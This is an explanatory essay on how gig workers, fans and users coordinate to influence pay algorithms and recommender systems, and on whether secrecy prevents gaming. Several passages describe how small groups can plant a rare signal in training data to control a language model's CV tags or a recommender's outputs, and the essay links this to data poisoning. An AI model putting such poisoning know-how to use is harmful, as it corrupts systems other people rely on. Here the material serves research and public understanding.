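Two DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7. When Bloomberg News published *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* in 2021, the minimum was $3, the group had 40,000 members, and Levy was rejecting about 99% of the jobs he was offered.

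Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports the best-known figures, from an informal experiment by drivers. Over about nine hours of work, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who picked their orders earned $21.15. The choosy drivers may have been more experienced or worked in better areas. Even if the comparison was fair, it shows only that drivers can earn more by being choosy themselves. It doesn't test the campaign's claim that declining orders also raises pay for other drivers.

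Sigg and colleagues built a model to examine that claim. Each order starts at $4, gains 25 cents with every refusal and goes back to a randomly chosen waiting driver, who may be the one who just refused it. An order therefore needs 12 refusals to reach $7. If a share *q* of the waiting drivers are members, a member delivers the order only if all 12 refusals and the final acceptance fall to members:

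P(a member takes the order) = *q*¹³

If half of the waiting drivers are members, this happens about once in 8,000 orders. If 90% are, it still happens only a quarter of the time. Outsiders take the remaining orders and collect the increases that members' refusals produced. By the model's formula, outsiders get an average of $4.25 per order in the first case and $5.14 in the second.

The result changes when drivers are scarce, because nobody else is free to take the order and the app keeps offering it to the same member until the pay reaches $7. At two deliveries an hour, members earn $6 an hour more than outsiders. Sigg and colleagues prove that in their model the average driver always gains from the campaign, but when there are many more drivers than orders, outsiders earn more than members. A surplus of drivers is common in this kind of work. Sigg and colleagues cite a large Asian city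 where 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs.

They suggest that members work in shifts, which would reduce the number of drivers waiting but also leave fewer members to refuse low-paying orders, so the tactic helps mainly when the group is large. The model leaves out customers who cancel because their dinner is late, and its 25-cent steps come from drivers' reports on forums. In Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?*, the researcher Cameron says that declining orders can work, particularly in very small areas. This fits the model better than the national membership figure does, since an order in Pennsylvania doesn't pay more because a driver in Texas would have refused it.

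### Logging off at the airport

Uber and Lyft raise fares when passengers outnumber available drivers, a practice called surge pricing. In May 2019, the television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that 120 to 150 drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, waited in the same car park and deliberately created shortages by switching off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (ABC7 News), Youn (2019) quotes a driver who said they did this five minutes before a plane landed. The driver said fares then surged by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and everyone switched their apps back on. Lyft responded that it could remove drivers who tampered with surge pricing.

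The drivers' account of what they did is credible. The log-off's effect on fares is less certain, because they timed it for when a planeload of passengers was about to request cars, and fares might have surged anyway. Comparing fares with those on similar evenings without a log-off would give a better estimate.

These drivers had an easier task than the members of #DeclineNow because they were all in one place, could see whether the others were cooperating, and got their reward within minutes. The passengers paid for that reward, though they had no say in what Uber and Lyft paid drivers.

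### Why a small group can teach a model something

DoorDash's drivers were responding to what looked like a fixed rule. When a model learns from users' data, a group can also change what the model learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group must be to do this.

Suppose a freelance platform trains a model to read CVs and tag them with skills. A group of freelancers wants the model to tag any CV that contains a certain unusual dash as a web developer's. Each member puts the dash in their CV and, if the platform allows it, changes their listed skill to web development. Everyone else's data stays the same. If the model always picks the most likely tag given its training data, then

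S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

- α is the fraction of the population that belongs to the group.
- S(α) is the group's success: the probability that the model gives the target tag to a randomly chosen person's CV after the dash has been added to it.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the largest share of the original population whose data may already contain the signal, here the dash.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly the original data contradicts the group. Among CVs with the dash, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely tag and that of the target tag. It can't exceed 1.

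The group only has to outweigh the people who already use the dash, not everyone on the platform, because only those people's CVs provide other data about what the dash means. Suppose 0.5% of freelancers take part, one CV in 10,000 already has the dash, and Δ takes its worst value, 1. Success is then at least 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or about 98%. If one CV in 100 already had the dash, the formula would give a negative number, so it wouldn't guarantee any success.

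Common signals are much harder to change. Solving the formula for α gives the fraction that guarantees a chosen level of success, S*:

α = Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − S*)

If half the population already uses a signal and Δ is 0.2, a group must include 50% of the population to guarantee 90% success. A campaign to make a feed treat ordinary "feminine" wording differently would be closer to this case than to the dash, because millions of people already write that way.

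Hardt and colleagues tested the theory with nearly 30,000 real CVs and a small language model, which they trained more than 2,000 times. When members could change both the text and the tag, fewer than 125 altered CVs out of 25,000 were enough to control the model's output reliably. When they could change only the text, about 10% of the people who already had the target skill had to take part, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the target skill to its list but did not consistently put it first.

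On a platform with 100 million users, even 0.5% is half a million people. The platform in this theory also does not try to defend itself, and a signal that works because it is rare may be easy to find and delete.

### One song in many playlists

Music services recommend songs to follow those already in a playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a group of fans trying to get an unknown artist into these recommendations. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on 980,000 playlists made by American Spotify users. Before training, they inserted the artist's song once into each of a random selection of these playlists.

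The song's position in the playlist greatly affected how often the model recommended it. When every fan put it at the end, the model hardly ever did. Putting it in a random place also failed for small groups. Tiny groups did best by inserting it right after the least popular song in each playlist. The model learns which songs tend to follow which. Almost half the songs in the data occur only once, so a single insertion after one of them can teach the model what comes next, whereas thousands of different songs already follow a worldwide hit.

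When the song was in 0.025% of the playlists, or about 245, the model recommended it up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would suggest. At that maximum, a song in one playlist out of 4,000 was recommended for about one in 160. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also give a figure of 40, which compares the song with ordinary songs that are equally rare. The model tends to recommend those songs less often than their share would suggest.

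Larger groups did better by placing the song just before one that was popular in their own playlists. A group with 2% of the playlists achieved about ten times the song's share this way, compared with 1.8 times for a typical song that was equally common.

Fans would need to know which songs are rare. The researchers collected Spotify's public play counts in 2024 and used them to estimate rarity, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of the playlists still achieved more than 85% of what it could have achieved with perfect information.

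Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced a song that suited the playlist. The losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity.

The study simulated fans by picking playlist owners at random. Real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists, which could help or hinder them. The simulation also counted recommendations rather than plays, and listeners may skip a song they don't know.

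### How a system loses a minority's tastes

The playlist fans promote a song they like, but many people in the TikTok campaigns boost posts they would not have chosen for themselves, to help others. Fedorova and colleagues developed a mathematical model of when this works.

The analysis begins with a preference matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each entry is a rating of how much the user truly likes the item. A second matrix contains the ratings users reveal through likes, views and comments, which differ from the true ratings if users click strategically. The recommender can't try every item on every user, so it works with a third matrix, a simplified version of the second.

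The simplification uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into patterns, each linking certain users to certain items. Every pattern has a singular value, which measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. The system keeps only the patterns whose singular values are above a cutoff, and the matrix built from them is called a low-rank approximation. A high cutoff represents a system that can't explore its users' tastes in detail.

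In an example with ten users and two items, eight users rate A at 1 and B at 0, and the other two do the reverse. The two patterns don't overlap, so each singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, which is √8 ≈ 2.83 for A and √2 ≈ 1.41 for B. If the cutoff is 1.6, the model keeps the pattern for A and drops the one for B. Its estimates for B's two fans are then zero for both items. It breaks ties in favour of the more popular item, so it recommends A to them, which they rated 0.

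Now two of A's fans decide to help by rating B at 0.9. The columns overlap, so the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of this matrix, which contains the sums of squares and the sum of products of the two columns:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| B | 1.8 | 2 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.62 |

The eigenvalues are 8.64 and 2.98, and the singular values are 2.94 and 1.72. The smaller singular value is now above 1.6, so the system learns both patterns. B's fans get B, while the two helpers still get A because they rate A higher.

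Both the number of helpers and the ratings they give matter:

| Fans of A who also rate B | Smaller singular value | Recommendations | Users' true liking for what they get | Sum of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | A for everyone | 8 | 10 |
| Two, at 0.5 | 1.52 | A for everyone | 8 | 11 |
| Two, at 0.9 | 1.72 | A for A's fans, B for B's fans | 10 | 11.8 |
| Five, at 0.9 | 1.56 | A for everyone | 8 | 14.5 |
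| Eight, at 0.9 | 1.02 | B for everyone | 2 | 17.2 |

Neither two half-hearted helpers nor five enthusiastic ones achieve anything. When most of A's fans also rate B highly, the two columns of ratings are so similar that the system treats them as one taste. If all eight fans help, that shared taste leans slightly towards B, and the system recommends B to eight people who have no interest in it.

Fedorova and colleagues give conditions that guarantee success. The majority and the minority must like entirely different items, and the fans of the niche item must like nothing else. (An appendix relaxes the assumption about separate tastes.) Helpers must rate the niche item below the rating that any majority user gives their own favourite. Finally, the cutoff must be higher than the minority's largest singular value before the campaign, and

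cutoff < √( min(M², η²*m* + F) − η × √*n* × V )

Here η (eta) is the rating that helpers give the niche item, *m* is the number of helpers and F is the sum of the squared ratings from its real fans. M is the smallest singular value among the majority's tastes, *n* is the number of popular items, and V is the highest total rating that the helpers give to any one popular item. Adding helpers increases the term η²*m*, but it also increases V, which is subtracted to guard against the mistake in the last row of the table.

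When all the conditions hold, the majority keep their favourites, the niche item's fans get theirs and nobody is worse off. The conditions are stricter than necessary. For two helpers at 0.9, the right-hand side is √(3.62 − 1.8) = 1.35, which is below the cutoff of 1.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the campaign will work, even though it does.

Real users would struggle to find the right rating because they don't know the cutoff or the singular values. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates a suitable η from estimates of these quantities and prove that it still works if the estimates are slightly wrong.

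### Why the platform may gain

The users in these campaigns are protesting against the platform, but a successful campaign can benefit it. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, it gains because users' true liking for what they get rises from 8 to 10 with two helpers. If it wants engagement, it gains from the extra ratings, which increase the total from 10 to 11.8. More engagement usually means more room for advertisements.

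When everyone helps, engagement reaches its highest value in the table, 17.2, but users' true liking falls to 2. A company that measured only engagement would consider this the best of the five outcomes.

### The Goodreads test

Fedorova and colleagues also tried a campaign on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. Given a reader's history and four books from 2015, the model had to pick the two the reader had put on their shelf.

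The model got at least one of the two right for 98.8% of 21,310 other readers, but it did much worse for people with less common tastes. The researchers tested it on readers who had shelved a book by one of ten little-known authors, using popular authors' books as the wrong answers. Across the ten authors, the model picked the little-known book in only 47 of 149 cases, or 32%. Choosing two of the four books at random would have found it half the time.

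The researchers then altered the training data to simulate a campaign. In the simulation, 80% of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books added one of ten little-known target books to their shelves, along with older books by one, three or seven of the target authors. When each of these readers added older books by just one target author, the retrained model picked the target book in 145 of 149 cases (97%). It picked Matthew Crow's book for all 15 readers, up from 1 of 15 before the change.

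Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but it would hardly have changed even if the model had started recommending the ten target books to people who don't want them. The wrong answers in that test were random books, which would seldom have included the targets.

The researchers expect that smaller groups would also succeed, but they did not test any. In their survey, 32 of 100 people had tried to influence others' feeds. These people acted on whatever posts they cared about, whereas the simulated readers all supported the same ten authors.

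### Getting people to join

A campaign that benefits everyone gives each person a reason to let others do the work. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem of free riding in 1965, and Hardt and colleagues apply it to algorithms. Suppose joining costs a person *c*, members receive a benefit equal to the group's success S(α), and outsiders receive a fraction γ (gamma) of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if

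S(α) − *c* > γ × S(α), or S(α) > *c* / (1 − γ)

If each member loses 0.1 by joining and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, people have a selfish reason to join only once the group's success exceeds 0.5. Until then, somebody has to take part even though they would be better off staying out. A fan who adds one song to a playlist may lose very little, but a delivery driver who refuses an order gives up money.

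#DeclineNow dealt with this by punishing dissent. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one of them, Josie Lindström, told Bloomberg News that she had suspended hundreds. She later quit because of the toxic atmosphere. Some drivers had reasonable objections, such as the fact that costs and pay differ between regions. The law professor Veena Dubal thought the shaming might have contributed to any success the group had, but pointed out that bonuses keep attracting new drivers who know nothing about the campaign.

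Fans of pop stars seem to organise more easily. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how millions of them develop a shared understanding of algorithms and coordinate their actions across platforms and countries. They already have leaders, places to talk and a cause they enjoy supporting.

Several groups may also try to influence the same system at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides the first theoretical framework for this and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines both multiple groups and noise. Noise is a practical concern for the playlist fans because their song gains almost no exposure if they put it in the wrong place.

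### The same methods in other hands

The same mathematics applies to people who want to deceive the public. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their results are closely related to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. A seller can use fake accounts to promote a product, and a hostile group can bury a book under bad reviews. The resulting data may closely resemble data from a campaign for a neglected author, because in each case many accounts suddenly behave in the same unusual way. Measures that stop this kind of manipulation can therefore also stop legitimate campaigns. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action against models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

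Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish the fans in their paper from attackers by requiring each fan to be a real user who adds no more than one song to a playlist. The one-song limit keeps the playlists enjoyable, but a platform can't easily check that a thousand playlists belong to a thousand people. The researchers warn that one person who controls many playlists could use the method for private gain. A famous artist could also use it, and would find a few hundred willing fans much faster than an unknown artist would.

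## Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Companies point to fake accounts, bought reviews and coordinated clicking when they explain why they keep their systems secret. They worry about gaming, which means raising a score or rank without improving what it is supposed to measure. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing the rules lets people learn them.
2. People who know the rules will game them.
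3. Gaming makes the system worse for everyone.
4. The rules must therefore stay hidden.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, found the argument that secrecy prevents gaming in credit scoring, fraud detection, insurance, tax audits and policing. When a consumer group asked four large American insurers for their scoring models, the insurers refused, claiming that confidentiality served the public. The US tax authority uses a score to decide whose returns to audit, but does not tell taxpayers the formula or their own scores. Cofone and Strandburg think gaming is a real danger in some of these areas, but is overstated as a general objection to disclosure.

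### What people learn without disclosure

People can sometimes discover rules that are meant to be secret. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues wrote in *Strategic Classification* (2015) that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues report in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) that volunteers in Germany donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who met in private chat groups to discuss how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

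These efforts don't show that outsiders learn the rules correctly. Most people in Popowski's experiment never identified the rule behind their feed. But people act on their guesses anyway, so a company that hides its rules still has to deal with attempts to game them, though those attempts may be based on wrong guesses.

People may also learn less from a published rule than companies fear. X's large weight for copying a post's link is public, but authors can't benefit by copying the link themselves, because the weight applies to the predicted chance that each viewer will copy it. They have to write something that other people want to pass on.

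### Who can use a rule they know

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game a rule only if it relies on signals loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about. People must also be able to change those signals, understand how the system combines them, and gain more from the better decision than they give up to make the change. A model that combines hundreds of signals is hard to game even if some are easy to change, because a person may have to change many at once.

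People can't change some of the signals that scoring systems use. In one of their examples, an employer prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. Telling an applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall about this preference wouldn't let her game the rule, because she can't change her height, but she could challenge it by arguing that short people are better at filling the lower shelves.

Other signals are easy to change but hard to keep up. An employee who hears that the boss will promote somebody hardworking can say "I'll work very hard", but that takes no effort, so it proves nothing. Working hard for several weeks is better evidence, though the employee may slack off after the promotion. The best signals are easy to produce for people who have the quality in question and hard for those who don't. A company that relies on such signals has less need to keep them secret.

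### Raising the pass mark

How much damage gaming does depends partly on how the decision-maker responds. Hardt and colleagues modelled this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or refusing people. Each applicant then decides whether to change their features, meaning the facts about them that the rule uses. An applicant with features *x* chooses the new features *x′* that maximise

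value of the decision on *x′* − cost of changing *x* into *x′*

Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a decision rule when people will change what it measures to get a better result. The decision-maker knows how hard each change is, anticipates the changes and picks the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has made them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books.

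In a simple example, an exam has a pass mark of 70, and people are qualified if they would score at least 70 without any tricks. Each extra point takes 1 unit of money or effort, and passing is worth 10 units. Anyone who would otherwise score at least 60 will then pass, assuming that people at exactly 60, who only break even, go ahead. The examiners anticipate this and raise the mark to 80. Now only people who would otherwise score at least 70 will pass, so the exam passes everyone who is qualified and nobody else. But an honest applicant at 72, who would have passed at the old mark without any tricks, now has to spend 8 units to gain eight more points.

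If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the examiners face these choices:

| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass, per 100 applicants | Qualified people who fail, per 100 applicants | Average cost of passing for a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 85 | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |

Milli and colleagues call the figure in the last column the social burden. They prove that this burden rises whenever a decision-maker becomes more accurate by adjusting its rule for gaming. Their proof assumes that looking worse takes no effort and looking better takes steadily more. Under that assumption, any rule works like a pass mark. Gaming lifts unqualified people over the mark, so the decision-maker can gain accuracy only by raising it, which makes passing harder for qualified people below the new mark.

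With the mark set at 80, the examiners make no mistakes and people who score above 80 lose nothing, but the burden falls on qualified people who score between 70 and 80. Gaming therefore doesn't make the system worse for everyone, because a decision-maker can protect itself by shifting the burden to honest people. Milli and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should often accept some gaming and choose a mark between 70 and 80. An aid organisation after an earthquake, for example, needs to avoid wasting supplies on false claims, but it also shouldn't make victims struggle to prove their need.

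### When points cost some people more

Raising a score is usually harder for some people than for others. Families with money can pay for test preparation, and aspiring influencers with money can buy followers instead of attracting them one at a time. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when one group finds it harder to raise its scores and the decision-maker has to use the same rule for both groups.

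Suppose half the applicants pay 1 per point, as before, and the other half pay 2. The first group can gain ten points before the cost exceeds the value of passing, and the second only five. With a mark of 80, qualified people in the second group who score between 70 and 75 fail. With a mark of 75, unqualified people in the first group who score between 65 and 70 pass. Any mark between 75 and 80 makes both mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that the decision-maker's best rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one, even if the decision-maker knows everyone's costs.

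Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the examiners think failing a qualified person is worse than passing an unqualified one, so they set the mark at 75. They then pay half of the second group's costs, reducing them to 1 per point. Since everybody can now gain ten points, the examiners can eliminate their mistakes by raising the mark to 80, but no applicant benefits. A person in the second group who scores 74 used to pay 2 for one point and now pays 6 for six. A person in the first group with the same score used to pay 1 and now also pays 6, and unqualified people in that group who score between 65 and 70 no longer pass.

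Groups can also bear different burdens when raising a score is equally hard for both but their starting scores differ. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A larger share of these Black borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores to pass a high cut-off. When the researchers assumed that every point was equally hard to gain, each increase in the cut-off widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. Because this difficulty was assumed rather than measured, the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

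### Guessing a hidden mark

People go to this trouble because they know the pass mark, so hiding it sometimes works. If the mark is secretly 70 and everybody believes it is 68, unqualified people raise their scores to 68 and fail, while qualified people pass without having to raise theirs. This is the best result in the example, but it depends on people guessing too low. If they guess 72, everyone with a score of 62 or more will pass.

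A company may instead raise the mark to guard against gaming and also hide it. Ghalme and colleagues call this an "optimistic firm" because it hopes people will guess closely enough for the higher mark to work as planned. In the exam, a mark of 80 works only if qualified people know they have to reach it.

| What applicants believe the mark of 80 to be | What they do | Qualified people who fail, per 100 applicants |
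|---|---|---|
| 78 | Those from 68 to 78 raise their scores to 78, and those from 78 to 80 do nothing | 10 |
| 80 | Those from 70 to 80 raise their scores to 80 | 0 |
| 82 | Those from 72 to 82 raise their scores to 82, and those from 70 to 72 give up | 2 |

Believing that the pass mark is 78 when it is 80 misjudges only the 2 applicants in 100 who score between the two. Yet it causes 10 in 100 to fail, because everyone who aims for 78 stops just short of 80.

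Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the decision-maker's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. In their model, hiding the rule can turn acceptances into refusals but never the reverse. Some of those refusals will be correct, since the published rule would have let in some unqualified people. If the published rule gets 3 decisions in 100 wrong and hiding it changes 10, at most 3 of the changes can fix a mistake. At least 7 then create a new one, so the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points. In general, secrecy is certain to raise the error rate if it changes more than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong. If it changes fewer, the error rate may rise or fall, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it fell.

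They also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used, after seeing some other applicants' features and results. When applicants saw only a few examples, secrecy raised the scoring system's error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 examples, far more than anyone could collect by asking friends.

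Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who guess the current rule from earlier ones, as students do when they look up last year's admission cut-offs. The decision-maker changes its rule as it learns from mistakes, but people respond to a weighted average of all the old rules. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the latest makes up only about a tenth of the average in the long run, so people keep preparing for rules that the decision-maker has dropped.

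In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1 / (1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight of each rule relative to the one after it. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. In other situations, the factor is the largest number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one. These results show that hiding a rule can hurt the institution that hides it. But they assume the least favourable sequence of applicants, so they don't predict how many more mistakes an actual university or bank would make.

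### Learning from friends

People can guess a hidden rule more easily if they know many others who have faced it. When the simulated Prosper applicants had seen few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified ones, though they would have got a loan if they had known the rule. That share fell as applicants saw more examples.

Prosper also recorded which of its users were friends. Ghalme and colleagues used this network to simulate what users would do if they learned only from their friends and their friends' friends. One well-connected user knew both people who had been approved and people who had been refused, correctly concluded that she would be approved, and changed nothing. Another would also have been approved without changing anything. But the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her application to fit it and was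 turned down. A third could have qualified with reasonable changes, but wrongly thought she would have to change too much and gave up.

These users are illustrations, and Ghalme and colleagues don't say how common each outcome was. Still, the examples show a problem with relying on friends for information. People often know others in a similar financial position, so someone whose friends have all been refused has little chance of seeing an approved application.

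### Revealing part of the rule

Companies can disclose their rules only in part. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker that announces several possible rules and secretly uses one of them. An employer might say that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. In the model, applicants prepare only if doing so guarantees that they would pass under every announced rule. Those who are already good at both have little to do, while weak applicants may find that preparing for both takes too much effort.

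In a test with artificial data, fully disclosing the rule led to 88.4% accuracy. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three to 99.2%. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. But the researchers designed the first data set to show how ambiguity can help, and real applicants may gamble on one topic instead of preparing for both. Being vague only about the pass mark is less useful, because it can't raise the best achievable accuracy.

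*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) compares firms that publish their algorithms with firms that don't, and finds that publishing benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions, even though its users are strategic. Together, these models don't support a general rule for or against secrecy. Whether secrecy helps depends on how well people guess, how many of them are near the cutoff, and whether the institution has already raised the cutoff.

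### Gaming or getting better

In the exam example, every extra point comes from gaming. Hardt and colleagues assume the same, because they judge a decision by the person's original features. But a person who studies for an exam may learn the subject. If someone at 65 studies until they deserve a 70, passing them at the original pass mark is correct, and raising it to 80 fails them even though they have improved.

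Cofone and Strandburg distinguish harmful gaming from two kinds of strategic behaviour that benefit society. People may become more deserving of a good decision, or they may correct a mistake the system would otherwise have made about them. Disclosing that debt affects credit scores can encourage borrowers to pay it off, which makes them less likely to default, but it can also encourage them to time payments to improve their scores without reducing that risk.

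How people respond depends on how much effort each option takes and on exactly what the system measures. If a video platform announces that it rewards videos that people finish, some creators will cut the dull parts and others will hold back the answer until the end. The platform could discourage the second tactic by also asking viewers whether they were glad they watched.

Better measurement costs a company money, while secrecy costs it little. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers are strategic too. A company may claim that its rules would be easy to game if disclosed, even though it could have built a system that was harder to game. Much of the harm from that choice falls on people who receive wrong decisions.

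### Who decides what counts as cheating

Platforms also decide which attempts to rise in their rankings are legitimate. They let creators pay them to promote a post, but treat buying the same number of views from someone else as cheating. There are good reasons for this distinction, since advertisements are usually labeled and bought views mislead people about a post's popularity, but platforms also earn money only from the promotion they sell.

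The sociologist Caitlin Petre and her colleagues Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund examined how platforms decide which ways of boosting engagement are appropriate. According to Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, they concluded that the rules and punishments seem to reflect companies' power and commercial interests more than any coherent idea of manipulation. They call this "platform paternalism" because platforms appear to be neutral umpires while doing what is best for their business. They want a wider range of content makers to have a say in the rules.

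*Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises Ziewitz's research among British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results, and describes what they do as partly "ethical work". The consultants have to judge for themselves whether a technique is acceptable. They can't simply look it up, because the search engine can reclassify the technique later.

Gillespie (2017) argues that search engines can't avoid judging whether participation is genuine or a tactical imitation, and that these judgements are implicitly political. In the campaigns to boost Black creators on TikTok, for example, someone has to decide whether clicking on a post to help its author counts as genuine interest.

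Some companies sell help with systems they keep partly secret. If a company sells this information to anyone who pays, it can hardly argue that giving it away would be dangerous. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, call such services "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". FICO sells borrowers information about how different data affect their credit scores. Tinder announced a coaching service, Tinder Concierge, to help people get more and better matches, but later abandoned it. Sax and Wang argue that such services give companies a reason to keep their systems confusing and give an advantage to people who can pay. Paid advice can also lead to real improvement, for instance by persuading somebody to pay off a debt.

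### Spam, fraud and tax audits

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a system is meant to catch people who intend to break the rules. If the tax authority announced that it audits everyone who deducts more than $5,000 for a home office, cheats would deduct $4,999. A thief with a stolen card would likewise keep every purchase below a published limit. These people can easily change the amounts the system checks, and they don't intend to become more honest.

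Honest taxpayers and cardholders also have less need to know such rules, because most of them pass without changing anything, like a person who scores 95 in the exam. Hiding the pass mark does the most harm when many qualified people are just below it and would have to raise their scores. This is common among loan applicants but should be rare among people who fill in their tax returns correctly.

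But secret filters also catch some honest people. The Yelp owner who lost all three of her reviews didn't know what had triggered the filter, so she could neither fix the problem nor show that the filter was wrong. Letting her appeal to a person who can see why the reviews were filtered would help her without publishing the filter's rules.

A spam filter may still work after it is published if it relies on things that spammers can't give up. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a harmful website defeats its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested a filter that accounts for how hard each feature is to change, using real review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador and simulated attempts to avoid detection. It was more accurate than a standard filter even when there was little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were partly wrong. Real spammers might find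 easier ways around it than the simulation allowed.

Companies can also limit secrecy to the parts of a system that need it. When the discussion site Reddit published its code, it withheld a component called "vote fuzzing" so that spam bots couldn't use the published code to manipulate votes. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this approach for companies in general, and want policymakers to ask what a company should disclose instead of whether it should disclose anything. For example, the report on Apple Card left out average credit limits for men and women, which a bank could publish without helping fraudsters.

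## How users' discoveries become public knowledge

New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 Apple Card applications after customers complained on Twitter. Most complaints about algorithms never come close to that kind of investigation. Other people have to notice the complaint, someone has to design a test that could prove it wrong, and often the company or an authority has to open its records.

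### From a screenshot to an inquiry

A user's discovery has to attract attention before it can become public knowledge, and whether it does depends partly on who is complaining. One of Apple's co-founders backed up the first famous complaint about Apple Card with one of his own. The same complaint from a customer with few followers might never have gone beyond the bank's helpline.

Other users then try to reproduce the result. Their tests can show that a screenshot is genuine, and they also produce rival explanations. For example, Twitter users suggested that the cropping software was reacting to the colour of a politician's tie. But these tests seldom show how common the problem is.

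A journalist, campaign group or researcher may then design a proper test. They decide beforehand what to compare, and they count every result, including the unremarkable ones. The volunteers who filled identical Instacart baskets at the same moment knew no more about the company's software than other shoppers, but they learned more because someone had organised them.

The company usually replies at about this point, and its reply is most useful when outsiders can check it. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to price tests at random, which the volunteers' screenshots could have contradicted. LinkedIn also described its own tests, but outsiders had no way to check its account.

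If the reply doesn't settle the dispute, a regulator or court can demand records and question staff. Few complaints get this far, and companies can make changes sooner. Goldman Sachs raised two wives' credit limits within days, and Twitter began testing uncropped photos two months before it published its study. A quick fix helps the people affected but can leave everyone else not knowing what caused the problem.

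| Case | Who noticed | Who tested | What they established | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com's ratings | Guests whose worst marks came out as 2.5 | Guests and academics | The scale started at 2.5, which flattered poor hotels | A scale from 1 to 10 since 2019 |
| Yelp's review filter | Business owners who had refused to advertise | Academics | No general difference in filtered ratings between advertisers and others | Courts dismissed the owners' lawsuits |
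| Twitter's photo cropping | A user who posted a picture of himself and a colleague | Users, then Twitter's researchers | A slight preference for white faces and a stronger one for women | Twitter stopped cropping standard-sized photos in its apps |
| Apple Card limits | Spouses who compared their limits | New York's regulator | No unlawful discrimination, but poor explanations | Earlier appeals and more information for customers |
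| Uber's share of fares | Drivers who asked passengers what they had paid | Academics, using drivers' own records | The share varies by trip and can exceed half | Drivers now see a weekly average |
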